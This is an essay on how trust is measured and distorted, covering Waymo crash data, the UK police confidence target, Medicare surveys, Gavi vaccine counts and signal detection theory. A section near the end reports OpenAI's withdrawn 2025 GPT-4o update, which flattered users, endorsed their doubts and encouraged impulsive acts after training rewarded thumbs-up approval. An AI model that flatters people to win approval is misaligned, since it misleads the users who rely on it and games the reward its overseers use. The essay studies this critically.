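AAA, the American motoring association, asks drivers whether they would trust a self-driving vehicle or be afraid to ride in one. In the 2025 survey, 13% said they would trust one, up from 9% a year earlier (Puma, *Fear in Self-Driving Vehicles Persists*), while 61% were afraid and 26% were unsure (KQAK, *AAA: Drivers Still Wary of Self-Driving Cars*). The earlier figures below come from Insurance Journal's *American Drivers Grow More Afraid of Driverless Vehicles* (2018), Teslarati (2024) and Kelley Blue Book.

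| Year | Afraid to ride | Would trust |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 73% | – |
| 2021 | 54% | – |
| 2022 | 55% | 15% |
| 2023 | 68% | – |
| 2024 | 66% | 9% |
| 2025 | 61% | 13% |

AAA surveyed only 888 adults in 2025, so the four-point rise in trust is about as large as chance could produce. The 13-point jump in fear between 2022 and 2023 is harder to explain by chance.

The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Trends in U.S. Drivers' Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (2026) reports a separate, larger survey of about 2,000 people a year on particular kinds of automation. Drivers increasingly trusted "Level 2" cars, which steer and control their speed while the driver stays in charge. They grew less trusting of cars that drive themselves and less comfortable with the idea of a fully automated taxi. But they grew more comfortable with fully automated trains, so they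 evidently don't object to automation in general.

The taxi question described "Level 5" automation, meaning a vehicle that can drive itself anywhere at any time. No Level 5 taxi exists, and today's driverless taxis are Level 4, meaning they drive themselves only under some conditions. Someone who doubts that a taxi could handle every road in all weather may well be right, even if existing taxis drive well in Phoenix.

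### People who have ridden in one

Bishop (2026), in *5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car*, reports a February Pew survey of 5,119 adults. Among people who had already ridden in a driverless car, 40% felt very or extremely comfortable with the idea of doing so, while only 5% of everyone else did. Batur and Pendyala, in *America meets the self-driving car*, surveyed 8,567 adults at about the same time and found that 72% of past riders and 21% of everyone else would be at least somewhat comfortable riding alone.

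Riding in driverless cars may make people comfortable with them, but comfortable people are also more likely to ride. About 7% of Batur and Pendyala's respondents had ridden in one, so the same figures imply that about 20% of comfortable people had done so, compared with under 3% of the rest. Riders also differed in other ways, including education. Of people with graduate degrees, 18.1% had ridden, compared with 3.1% of those with some college education.

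Even if riding in driverless taxis makes people more comfortable with them, a ride is poor evidence of how often they crash. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several cities, has an injury crash about once every 1.5 million miles, compared with about once every 265,000 miles for human drivers in the same places. A passenger who rode ten miles a day would need 73 years to cover 265,000 miles. She would soon notice if the car swerved or braked for no reason, but she couldn't tell from her own trips whether it was as safe as a human driver or five times safer. Riders who feel safer after a few trips are probably giving those trips too much weight, a habit that Schlicker and colleagues described.

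Living near driverless taxis may also make people more accepting of them. In a market survey reported by InsideEVs, about 30% of parents in areas that Waymo serves said they would let their children ride in one, compared with 12% elsewhere. YouGov's *Tracking Waymo's appeal* reports that Americans' impression of Waymo declined in 2026 even as more of them considered using it.

### Waymo compared with human drivers

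The main peer-reviewed comparison is *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), part of Waymo's own research. It covers 56.7 million miles driven with nobody behind the wheel and sorts crashes into 11 types. The largest reduction in crash rate relative to the human benchmarks was for collisions between vehicles at intersections.

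Waymo has since extended the comparison to 271.3 million miles, up to June 2026, using the same methods. It calculates the human baseline as follows:

1. Take police-reported crashes and total miles driven in the counties where Waymo operates, for passenger vehicles on roads other than freeways.
2. Give more weight to the neighbourhoods where Waymo drives most, since crash rates differ within a city.
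3. Raise the number of injury crashes to allow for the 32% that people don't report to the police.
4. Count vehicles in crashes, not crashes. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then collide, that is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. Waymo's rate is of the second kind, so the human rate must be too.

The figures for Waymo and for human drivers both include crashes regardless of who was at fault, and both count injuries to anyone inside or outside the vehicle. The last column below shows how many serious crashes would be expected of human drivers over Waymo's mileage, which is the human rate multiplied by that mileage.

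| Area | Miles driven (millions) | Injury crashes per million miles, Waymo | Same, human drivers | Difference | Crashes with a serious injury or death: Waymo / expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | −71% | 1 / 9 |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | −90% | 2 / 32 |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | −65% | 0 / 10 |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | −84% | 0 / 4 |
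| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | −87% | 0 / 2 |
| All | 271.3 | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% | 3 / 58 |

The difference between cities comes mostly from human drivers' injury rate, which is nearly three times as high in San Francisco as in Los Angeles. Waymo's own rate is only slightly lower in San Francisco.

The correction for unreported crashes is the most debatable step, because it uses a national estimate that may not fit these cities. Without it, the human rate would be about 2.6 injury crashes per million miles instead of 3.77, and Waymo's rate would still be lower, by 74%. In Los Angeles, the reduction would shrink from 65% to about 49%.

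The baseline also includes drunk drivers, distracted drivers and old cars. A sober, attentive person with a new car is safer than average, so her risk would fall by less than 82% if she took a Waymo instead. Waymo would like to make that comparison but lacks figures for how many miles such people drive. There is also no public data for human taxi drivers, who are the most natural alternative for a passenger.

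Waymo's safety advantage over human drivers varies greatly by type of crash. At intersections, its cars were in 15 injury crashes with other vehicles, where human drivers would have had about 404. They were in seven injury crashes involving pedestrians, compared with an expected 93. The difference was smaller for rear-end injury crashes, with 88 compared with an expected 169, and these made up nearly half of all Waymo's injury crashes. The published totals don't record who was at fault, so they don't show how often the Waymo was the car in front.

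*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types in driverless cars from all reporting companies with the mix in human driving. This provides a partial check that doesn't depend on mileage data. Crash types that driverless cars avoid especially well should make up a smaller share of their crashes than of human drivers' crashes. The results are consistent with Kusano's, but the comparison can't show whether driverless cars crash less overall.

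### Too few miles to judge deaths

Waymo doesn't publish a separate comparison for deaths because its cars have not driven far enough for a meaningful one. If human drivers in these cities were in one fatal crash per 100 million miles, they would average about 2.7 fatal crashes over the distance Waymo has driven. Cars exactly as dangerous as those drivers would still have a 7% chance of having none over that distance, so even a record with no fatal crashes would not quite meet the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

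Deaths are also counted as serious crashes, a category where the evidence is stronger. Waymo had three serious crashes when 58 were expected, a difference that is very unlikely to be luck. Waymo relies on police reports to classify these crashes and marks a case as "unknown" if it can't get the report in time, so the true number may be higher. But even if ten more crashes turned out to be serious, Waymo would still have 78% fewer than expected.

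### Who supplied the numbers

Waymo counts its own miles and reports its own crashes. It publishes the data behind its results, so outsiders can redo the calculations. NHTSA can investigate if it suspects a company's reports are wrong. *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem* (Hawkins, 2026) notes that some safety advocates consider the data incomplete.

Insurance claims are a better check, since other drivers and injured people file the claims against Waymo. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of claims over 25.3 million miles. Waymo had 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for injuries than human drivers. Compared with people driving recent cars, the reductions were 86% and 90%, so newer vehicles explain little of the difference. The study isn't fully independent,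 because the insurer Swiss Re carried it out with Waymo.

### Risks and faults that a crash rate misses

A driverless taxi can behave dangerously without hitting anything, and crash rates don't capture such behaviour. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety cites Phil Koopman's 2025 blog post about Waymo for incidents in which driverless taxis passed stopped school buses with their stop signs out, drove through active police scenes and made illegal U-turns. A parent who becomes more cautious after hearing about a school bus incident is responding to real evidence of how the taxi behaves around children, though she can't judge from one incident how common such behaviour is.

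The crash rate also responds slowly to changes in safety, because it pools data from every version of the software. If a faulty update doubled the rate of injury crashes over Waymo's latest ten million miles, the published rate would rise only from 0.67 to about 0.70 per million miles. Checking whether trust followed the change, as in the example of the X-ray software, would require figures for recent months alone.

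A low crash rate is evidence mainly of a company's competence, not of its honesty. If a company's taxi knocks someone down, the crash counts once whether managers show investigators the whole video or only the first half. A company that showed only half could have the lowest crash rate in the country and still give regulators good reason to doubt everything it tells them. To judge its honesty, regulators would have to compare its reports with evidence it doesn't control, such as police records, witnesses' videos and insurance claims.

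### Two companies in San Francisco

One company's record is also weak evidence about another's. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024) compared the early driverless services of Waymo and Cruise in San Francisco. Waymo's cars crashed less often per mile than the human benchmark, while Cruise's crashed significantly more often. The comparison covered only about one million miles for Waymo and 750,000 for Cruise, and most crashes are minor.

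A San Franciscan who knew these results and trusted only Waymo would have shown good discrimination. But AAA asked about "self-driving vehicles", so she could not have said that she trusted one company and not the other. She might have answered "unsure", and a pollster could not have told her apart from someone who had never heard of either company.

### Where low trust looks too low

The record shows quite clearly that a Waymo on the city streets of San Francisco, Phoenix or Los Angeles is no more likely to be in an injury crash than a car with an average human driver. A resident who avoids the taxis because they believe otherwise trusts them too little. Passengers have further reason for confidence, because airbags went off in Waymo's own vehicles 95% less often than in cars driven by people. This measure is closer to a passenger's own risk than a count that includes pedestrians.

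Public opinion can be compared most closely with the taxis' safety record in Los Angeles. *USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars* (2026) reports that most of the 1,280 county residents surveyed between February and May were sceptical of the taxis' safety, and that only 5% had recently used one. In 67 million miles of driving there, Waymo had no crashes with a serious injury, where human drivers would have had about ten. If the sceptics think the taxis are more dangerous than ordinary traffic, they are probably wrong about Waymo. But they may mean that the taxis aren't yet safe enough for them, and the crash rate can't show whether that view is mistaken, because people may reasonably want more from a machine than from an average driver.

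The evidence is weaker in Atlanta. Waymo has had no serious crashes there, but only two were expected, so a company no safer than human drivers would have about a 15% chance of the same result. Caution is also reasonable about freeways, where Waymo still has too few miles for a comparison, about snow, since none of these cities gets much, and about any company that hasn't published a comparable record.

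Some objections to driverless taxis aren't about crashes. In the AAA Foundation's 2025 survey, 68% of drivers were very or extremely concerned that someone might hack a Level 5 car, and 61% were equally concerned about data privacy. In a market survey described in hi-tech.ua's *Robotaxis still not mainstream*, 42% of respondents would refuse a driverless taxi even if it were completely safe. Some of them may not have believed the premise, but the rest weren't refusing because of a mistake about safety that better statistics could correct.

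Researchers can't call AAA's figure of 13% too low as it stands, because the question specifies no company, city or risk. A Gallup question comes closer to a belief that they can check, though it also covers every company at once. James's *More Americans See Driverless Car Future; Few Show Interest* reports that 13% of Americans considered fully driverless vehicles the safest option on the roads in October 2025, down from 18% in 2018.

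An earlier study found that Waymo had 80% fewer injury crashes than human drivers over its first 7.1 million miles. That is close to the current figure of 82%, but the evidence is now far stronger. People who followed that evidence should have become more confident over these years, at least about Waymo, yet AAA's survey measured trust at 15% in 2022 and 13% in 2025. Most Americans have probably never seen the crash figures, so the figures had little chance of affecting their opinions.

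### Why the method is harder to apply to a chatbot

Crash rates are a useful measure of driverless taxis' safety because a crash is usually obvious, everyone can agree on what counts as one, and human drivers on the same streets provide a comparison. General chatbots lack these advantages. A man who gets the wrong dose for his medicine from a chatbot may never find out, or may blame the illness, and nobody files a report when a chatbot flatters him in a quarrel with his brother.

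It is also unclear what to divide a chatbot's mistakes by. Miles on city streets are roughly similar to one another, but one question to a chatbot may be about a soup recipe and the next about chest pain. A chatbot that got 1% of all answers wrong could be excellent if the errors were all in recipes and dangerous if they were all in medicine. The overall rate would also change if people began asking different questions, even if the chatbot stayed the same.

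Choosing a baseline is even harder. The man with the medicine might otherwise ask a pharmacist or a friend, use a search engine, or guess, and the chatbot could be worse than the pharmacist but better than a guess. Researchers can avoid some of these problems by choosing one task and one group of users, such as patients who ask about drug doses, and having pharmacists check a sample of the answers. That would give them a benchmark for trust in the chatbot's advice on doses, but not in the chatbot as a whole.

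## Police forces, hospitals and a chatbot rewarded for approval

Waymo earns nothing directly when AAA's trust figure rises, so it has little reason to push the figure up. Other scores have affected how much money a hospital or health ministry gets, how a government judges a police chief, and which replies a chatbot learns to give. A score used in these ways can stop measuring what it used to measure.

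### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

The economist Charles Goodhart, then an adviser at the Bank of England, wrote in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once officials rely on it for control, an observation now known as Goodhart's law. He was writing about monetary policy, where links between interest rates and the money supply had looked stable until central banks tried to use them.

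A year later the psychologist Donald Campbell made a broader claim, now called Campbell's law. He argued that the more people use a number to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the work it is meant to measure. One of his examples was President Nixon's crackdown on crime. Campbell wrote that its main effect was to distort the crime statistics, because police left some offences unrecorded and moved others into less serious categories.

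Suppose the health authority in the audit town offers its hospital a bonus for every point of public trust in the X-ray software above 62%. The hospital could respond in three ways:

- improve the service, by buying software that misses fewer tumours
- manage impressions, by putting up billboards like the other town's
- alter the measurement, by getting the pollster to interview only patients whose scans were clear

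If £100,000 spent on better software raised the score by one point, and the same sum spent on billboards raised it by three, the bonus would reward billboards more than software. Before the bonus, a rise in the score was decent evidence of better software, because residents mostly relied on the audit results in the local paper. Afterwards, a rise might only reflect better advertising.

Honest publicity is harder to classify. If residents wrongly believe that the software misses half of all tumours, the hospital can raise the score by telling them the audited rate, which also makes their trust more accurate. Unlike the billboards, honest publicity wouldn't work if the software were bad, because the hospital would have nothing good to report.

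### A single target for the police

In May 2008 four chief constables in England and Wales announced they were abandoning the government's system of performance measures because it distorted their priorities and led to unethical practices. Fleming and McLaughlin (2012), in *Through a different lens*, describe how the Labour government then dropped all its central targets on crime and detection and kept a single target, which was to raise public confidence. The confidence target was partly an attempt to escape the problems that Campbell described.

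The Home Office's *Home Secretary challenges police to be answerable to the public* (2009) set the target at 60% by March 2012, up from a baseline of 45%. Every force on its list had to gain at least 12 points, and those with the lowest scores generally had to gain more. Cleveland's target was 66.0%, up from 54.0%, and South Wales's was 59.2%, up from 38.7%.

The score was the share of people in the British Crime Survey, a large government survey of households, who agreed that the police and local councils were dealing with the anti-social behaviour and crime issues that matter locally. The question covered both institutions at once, so a resident who approved of the police but not the council had no good answer. Charlton and Morton report in *Exploring public confidence in the police and local councils in tackling crime* that 46% agreed in the question's first year and 29% gave no opinion.

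That last group mattered a great deal to anyone trying to reach 60%. In *Public perceptions*, Parfrement-Hopkins and Green report that by 2009/10, 51% agreed, 20% disagreed and 29% still had no opinion. To gain the remaining nine points, the police could win over almost half of the people who disagreed or just under a third of those with no opinion. The second group was probably easier to persuade. Many of them may have had little contact with the police, and if so, they would notice a leaflet sooner than better policing.

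### Newsletters, patrols and posters on buses

To help forces meet the target, the Home Office commissioned a review of what raises confidence. *Improving public confidence in the police* (Rix, Joshua and colleagues, 2009) put four tactics in the category with the best evidence. One was neighbourhood policing, provided that forces combined foot patrols with asking residents about their priorities and solving the problems they raised. Another was local newsletters. Both qualified because evaluations had found that they raised confidence, although newsletters, unlike patrols, tell people about police work without changing it.

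The review recommended newsletters with real content, such as what local agencies had done about particular problems and what they planned to do next. But it also listed police officers speaking badly of their own service in public as a pitfall. An officer who truthfully tells a neighbour that the night shift is short-staffed may lower the confidence score, but she gives the neighbour a better idea of what to expect from the police.

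The best evidence on newsletters comes from an experiment in spring 2008, before the target existed. Hohl, Bradford and Stanko (2010) describe it in *Influencing trust and confidence in the London Metropolitan Police*. Every household in three London wards received a newsletter, 17,117 in total, and households in four other wards received none. The newsletters described what the local team had done about residents' concerns. Interviewers spoke to about 2,800 people over three months, some before the delivery date and some after.

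Residents' average rating of how good a job the local police were doing, on a five-point scale, rose from 3.13 to 3.29 in the wards that got newsletters. In the other wards it fell from 3.41 to 3.35, a change that could be due to chance. Views of how fairly the police treat people did not change significantly. Ratings of police effectiveness fell everywhere, perhaps because newspapers were reporting many fatal stabbings of teenagers, but they fell less in the newsletter wards. So in those three wards overall confidence rose while residents' opinion of how well the police did their main jobs fell, which the overall score alone would not have shown. Jackson and Bradford (2010), in *What is trust and confidence in the police?*, similarly found that overall confidence sums up many separate judgements.

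Hohl and colleagues also estimated that an unsatisfactory encounter with an officer lowered a person's rating by 0.97 points, about eight times the newsletter's effect of 0.12. If both estimates are causal, sending a newsletter to every household raises a ward's average rating about as much as sparing one resident in eight a bad encounter, and surely costs less. The estimate for bad encounters may not be causal, though, because people who dislike the police may judge their encounters more harshly.

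Hohl and colleagues, whose study the Metropolitan Police funded, insist that communication works only alongside real activity. That is sensible, but their experiment did not test it. All three newsletters described work the police had done, so nobody knows how residents would have reacted to an equally well-written newsletter about work that hadn't happened. The researchers acknowledge the risk that forces will exaggerate successes and leave out failures. They also interviewed people within a few weeks of a single delivery, so the effect may have faded later.

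Publicity had a legitimate purpose, because some low confidence probably rested on a mistaken belief about crime. In the 2009/10 survey, 66% of people thought that crime had risen nationally, although the same survey's count of people's own experiences showed that it had fallen since 1995. Forces were also interested in public relations before the target existed. Press Gazette's *Police PR spending up 13 per cent FoI survey reveals*, which seems to date from the year before the target, covers an investigation by The Times and mentions concerns that some forces were withholding information about serious crimes to influence the news.

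### What inspectors found

Along with the target, the government had introduced the Policing Pledge, ten promises on matters such as how quickly police answer emergency calls and how often they hold public meetings. An outside body, Her Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary (HMIC), tested whether forces kept these promises. For HMIC's *Responsive Policing* (2009), inspectors interviewed officers and residents, made unannounced visits and posed as members of the public. *Report urges police improvements* (2009) lists no force as excellent, eight as good, 33 as fair, and Suffolk and Cumbria as poor. HMIC's report on Suffolk (2009) defined "poor" as below an acceptable level and needing immediate action.

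Suffolk and Cumbria had baseline confidence scores of 50.9% and 52.8%, among the higher ones in the country. In January 2010, four months after Cumbria's force received its "poor" grade, the Home Office published new figures that put it at 56%, among the best in the country. *Cumbria Constabulary lauch campaign to build on public confidence success* (2010) reports that the force announced a month of publicity, including posters on buses, to tell residents how well it was doing.

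The two results don't necessarily conflict. The Pledge was about service standards, and people in a quiet rural county may reasonably feel that the police are dealing with the little crime there is. In that case the score partly reflected where people lived. The gain from 52.8% to 56% is also small enough to be chance, because the survey interviewed only about a thousand people a year in each force area. Still, Cumbria's residents would have learned more about their police from a poster that gave both the score and the grade.

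The government advertised too. Police Professional's *Lack of public awareness leads to new Pledge publicity drive* quotes the home secretary, Alan Johnson, promising that neighbourhood officers would spend 80% of their time on the beat. He hoped that knowing about such standards would give people more confidence to report crimes. In March 2010 the Advertising Standards Authority ruled that the advertisements, which cost £1.9 million, were misleading. According to Fleming and McLaughlin, the advertisements did not make clear that the promises covered only neighbourhood teams, or that some forces had not committed to the core promises. Fleming and McLaughlin think the ruling tainted everything connected with the confidence agenda.

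### Did the target work?

Agreement rose from 46% in the year to September 2008 to 51% in 2009/10. Some of this rise may reflect better conditions. The share of people who saw a high level of anti-social behaviour in their area fell from 17% in 2008/09 to 14% in 2009/10, the lowest since the survey began tracking it. Every force also had a target, so there was no comparison group. Forces with unusually low baselines would tend to rise somewhat by chance alone, and the Home Office had asked most of those forces for the largest gains.

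In June 2010 Theresa May, home secretary in the new coalition government, abolished both the target and the Pledge. She told police leaders that "Targets don't fight crime" (Russell, 2010, *May ditches police pledges*) and instead promised local crime data, regular public meetings and an elected official over each force (May, 2010, *Police reform*). The score kept rising, so confidence evidently didn't need a target to increase. Official figures published in October 2011 put agreement at 54%, up from 52% a year earlier, and also showed marked falls in vandalism.

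The target lasted only 15 months, so it was never fully tested. Forces did real policing work and a good deal of publicity, but there is no sign in the record that they altered the measurement. That would have been hard because the police did not run the British Crime Survey, although they do record their own crime figures.

### Hospitals paid partly on patients' answers

Since October 2012, Medicare, the US federal insurer for older and disabled people, has tied part of hospitals' pay to a patient survey. It withholds a small share of their basic payments, 1% at first and later 2%, and redistributes the money according to how well they perform. The survey makes up a quarter of each hospital's performance score (originally 30%), and most of the rest comes from measures such as deaths, infections and costs. A hospital with $100 million in basic payments therefore has about $2 million at stake,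 roughly $500,000 of which depends on the survey.

The survey goes to a random sample of adults after they leave hospital. Most of its questions ask about what happened, such as how often nurses listened carefully, which patients are well placed to report. For questions that ask how often something happened, only the answer "always" counts towards payment, much as only "strongly agree" counts in the Vaccine Confidence Index.

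Two of the questions asked how often pain was well controlled and how often staff did everything they could to help with it. As deaths from opioids rose, doctors and politicians worried that hospitals were prescribing more of these drugs to get better answers. A patient who goes home with sixty opioid tablets might well say that staff did everything they could, and only find out months later that he can't stop taking them. He knows better than anyone how much pain he was in, but when he answers the survey he can't yet judge whether the treatment was good for him.

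In 2016 Medicare decided to stop counting the pain questions towards payment. It said that it knew of no scientific study linking hospitals' scores on these questions to their opioid prescribing, and that pain control remained a proper part of care. It then replaced them with questions about how staff talked to patients about pain, and in 2019, after Congress passed a law on opioids, it removed those as well. The decision to stop counting the questions was a precaution, since many doctors believed the payment incentive increased opioid prescribing but nobody had shown that it did. It also meant that a hospital that left patients in needless pain would no longer lose money for it.

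### Satisfied patients and safe ones

Doctors who worried about patient surveys often cited *The Cost of Satisfaction*, a 2012 study by Joshua Fenton and colleagues. The study used a national survey of about 52,000 American adults and followed over 36,000 of them for nearly four years on average. Compared with the least satisfied quarter, the most satisfied quarter spent about 9% more on health care and on prescription drugs, were more likely to be admitted to hospital, and had a 26% higher risk of death (95% confidence interval, 5% to 53%).

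One explanation is that very ill people see their doctors more, get more attention and feel grateful for it. Fenton and colleagues adjusted for health and illness, and when they left out the sickest people, the difference in mortality grew to 44%. This counts against the simplest version of the explanation, but a survey can't record everything a doctor knows about a patient's prospects. The study also can't show that anyone was harmed when Medicare tied hospital payments to patient surveys, because its data come from before that change and cover people's general satisfaction with their doctors, mostly outside hospital.

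Most other research points the opposite way. In a 2013 review of 55 studies, Cathal Doyle and colleagues found that better patient experience was consistently associated with safer and more effective care, across many diseases and settings. Most of these studies were observational too, so other explanations are possible, but the studies are numerous and varied. A causal link is also plausible, because a nurse who listens carefully is more likely to hear that a patient is allergic to penicillin, and a patient who understands her discharge instructions is more likely to follow them.

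Doyle's review is the better guide to whether patient experience usually goes with safe care, and it gives good reason to ask patients about their experience. It doesn't show whether hospitals should be paid according to the answers, because, as Goodhart pointed out, a correlation may not last once people rely on it. In 2017 Irene Papanicolas and colleagues examined the payments directly. Hospitals' scores had improved modestly since 2008, but the researchers found no evidence that the programme had contributed. The payments may have been too small to do much good or harm.

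### Twenty dollars for each extra child

The clearest example of altered measurement comes from vaccination. The vaccine alliance Gavi paid governments $20 for each additional child who received three doses of the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. The payments rewarded coverage rather than confidence, so this is not direct evidence about trust, but it shows how measurement can be altered when the body that gets the money also does the counting.

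Health ministries compile their official reports from clinics' records. In 2008 Stephen Lim and colleagues compared these reports with household surveys, in which interviewers ask parents about their children's vaccinations and look at the children's vaccination cards.

| Additional children vaccinated under the scheme | Number | Payment due at $20 each |
|---|---|---|
| According to official reports | 13.9 million | $278 million |
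| According to household surveys | 7.4 million | $148 million |

Gavi had actually paid about $290 million. The survey estimate had an uncertainty range of 5.7 to 9.2 million children, well below the official count. Lim and colleagues concluded that such payments encourage countries to report too many vaccinations.

Some of the gap between the ministries' figures and the household surveys may be honest error. A clinic may count doses given to children from the next district, or a ministry may not know how many children live in the country. Some governments had over-reported vaccinations before Gavi paid anyone, and Gavi did require audits of countries' data. Both the surveys and the ministries' figures show that millions more children were vaccinated, so countries improved the service while also inflating the numbers. Only the household surveys made it possible to tell how much of the reported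 gain was real.

### A chatbot trained on thumbs-up

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered people. Most of what outsiders know comes from OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI had reasons to describe its own mistake kindly, but its account includes the embarrassing admission that managers had overruled their own testers.

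OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes replies to a prompt, a set of reward signals rates each reply, and training makes replies like the highly rated ones more likely. The signals cover whether a reply is correct, helpful and safe, among other things, and developers decide how much each signal counts. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks.

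A made-up example shows why the weight matters. A user announces that he will quit his job tomorrow to sell candles. The model could answer candidly, which earns 0.8 for quality and 0.4 for likely approval, or flatter him, which earns 0.5 for quality and 0.9 for approval. The total reward is

reward = (1 − *w*) × quality + *w* × approval

where *w* is the weight on approval.

| Weight on approval | Reward for candid reply | Reward for flattering reply |
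|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.70 |

The candid reply scores higher until the weight on approval passes 0.375, after which training pushes the model towards flattery, even if nobody intends it. At a low weight, approval might usefully break ties between equally accurate replies, and OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal that had been limiting flattery. User ratings probably amplified the shift, and in some cases the model's memory of earlier conversations made the flattery worse. The updated model praised users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts.

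OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it. The update did well on the company's standard automated tests, but none of the tests used to approve releases measured flattery. OpenAI also gave the new model to a small number of users and compared results, and these users seemed to like it. That comparison relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and similar feedback had helped to train the model, so a model that had learned to win approval was likely to pass. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. The company released it anyway because users' reactions were positive, and later said this was "the wrong call".

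The release finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday OpenAI had seen enough problems to change the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. In its first public statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. The candle-seller might click thumbs-up tonight and regret it in six months, but the feedback would include only the thumbs-up. Hospital patients who answered a question about pain soon after going home were in a similar position.

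Asking users whether they trusted the model would probably not have caught the problem, since people in experiments rated a flattering chatbot as slightly more honest and capable than one that disagreed with them. OpenAI mostly chose other remedies, saying it would add tests for flattery, give more weight to experts who try out a model, and block a release over problems such as deception or unreliability even when user tests look good.

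### Who gains when trust in AI rises

No government or company has publicly tied anyone's pay or funding to how much the public trusts AI. Nothing like the police target or the Medicare survey exists for the scores that Gillespie and colleagues or Morning Consult publish. Many organisations would still benefit if those scores rose.

In January 2026 the British government expanded a programme of free AI training, aiming to reach 10 million workers by 2030, and said it wanted Britain to adopt AI faster than any other G7 country. The training may well teach people when to doubt a chatbot. But a government that has promised rapid adoption will welcome a rising trust score whatever caused it, and will find a falling one awkward even if people have learned something true. The Home Office was in this position in 2009, when it set the police confidence target and also paid for the advertisements.

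AI companies pay for campaigns to improve their image. In February 2026 Anthropic bought advertisements during the Super Bowl, the most expensive airtime on American television, to promise that its chatbot Claude would stay free of advertising. In them, Anthropic mocked the idea of a chatbot that slips sales pitches into personal advice. Sam Altman, whose company OpenAI was about to introduce advertisements in ChatGPT, called the campaign dishonest because OpenAI had said its advertisements would not work that way. Users can check Anthropic's promise, since they would see any advertisements that appeared in Claude. Most of what they need to know about a chatbot, such as how often it is wrong about medicine, is much harder for them to see. A campaign could therefore raise trust in a chatbot's medical advice without giving any evidence about that advice.

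Other firms, such as KPMG, which sells assurance services, have a less direct interest. Morning Consult sells brand tracking to companies, and a company that pays to follow its trust score every day presumably hopes to raise it. Low scores need the same scrutiny as high ones, because some people gain from them too. Campaigners for stricter laws can cite public distrust as a reason to act, and a company that presents itself as more careful than its rivals benefits if people distrust them.

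These organisations would find it difficult to alter the measurement while independent pollsters ask the questions. They can more easily choose which result to publicise, such as the higher or lower of the Melbourne survey's two figures for acceptance of AI. Chatbot training comes closest to payment by score. A developer that rewards a model for users' approval may produce one that people rate as more trustworthy. If enough people use it, national trust scores could rise even though nobody set out to raise them.

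## Designing a survey that separates warranted from unwarranted trust

A survey could distinguish trust won by flattery from trust won by accuracy if it asked about particular systems whose quality independent testers had already measured. A flattering manner would raise trust in accurate and inaccurate chatbots alike, whereas honest evidence should raise trust mostly in the accurate ones. Stafford's *Helping people spot misinformation* traces the mathematics for this kind of problem to studies of radar operators in the Second World War, who had to decide whether a blip was a plane or static. An operator who reported every blip would never miss a bomber, but he would be failing to distinguish planes from static.

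### Two publics and a campaign

Suppose that ten chatbots answer patients' questions about drug doses. Pharmacists have checked them and found that five meet a published standard and five fail it. A survey then asks people whether they would rely on each one. The hit rate, *H*, is the share of answers about the five good chatbots that express trust. The false-trust rate, *F*, is the same share for the five bad ones. Signal detection theory combines the two rates in two ways:

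discrimination: *d′* = z(*H*) − z(*F*)

general willingness to trust: *c* = −½[z(*H*) + z(*F*)]

Pfänder and Altay (2025), in *Belief in & interventions against misinformation*, give the same formulas for news, with true stories in place of good chatbots. The function z converts a percentage into the point on a bell curve that has that percentage of the curve to its left, measured in standard deviations from the middle. Half the curve lies to the left of the middle, so z(50%) is 0, while z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. If people trust good and bad chatbots equally often, *d′* is 0. The value of *c* is negative when people lean towards trusting and positive when they lean towards doubting.

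| Public | *H* | *F* | Raw trust score | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 60% | 70% | 0.59 | −0.55 |
| B | 60% | 20% | 40% | 1.09 | 0.29 |
| A after a campaign | 90% | 75% | 82.5% | 0.61 | −0.98 |

Public A has a much higher raw score, but public B is far better at telling the chatbots apart. Under the model, members of public B would favour a good chatbot over a bad one about 78% of the time, and members of public A about 66%. (Steyvers's participants managed about 59% with single answers.) If public B became as willing to trust as public A without getting worse at telling the chatbots apart, its rates of trust would be 86% for the good chatbot and 50% for the bad one, both better than public A's.

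The campaign raises public A's score by 12.5 points but barely changes *d′*, which goes from 0.59 to 0.61. Even 1,000 independent answers about good chatbots and 1,000 about bad ones would be too few to detect that change. *d′* holds steady even though *F* rises by more points than *H*, because z stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. When *H* goes from 80% to 90%, its z-value rises by 0.44, and when *F* goes from 60% to 75%, its z-value rises by 0.42.

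The campaign still did harm. Out of 100 decisions about good chatbots and 100 about bad ones, public A used to make 80 mistakes, refusing 20 good chatbots and trusting 60 bad ones, and now it makes 85. So *d′* describes how well people can tell good systems from bad ones, but a reader needs *H* and *F* to see how often people make mistakes.

### What the formulas take for granted

A simpler measure would be *H* minus *F*. It falls from 20 points to 15 during the campaign, which would suggest that public A's judgement got worse. Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, in *Re-Examining the Bad News Game*, object to such subtractions because they mix discrimination with a general tendency to believe or doubt. The measure *d′* separates the two, but only under some assumptions.

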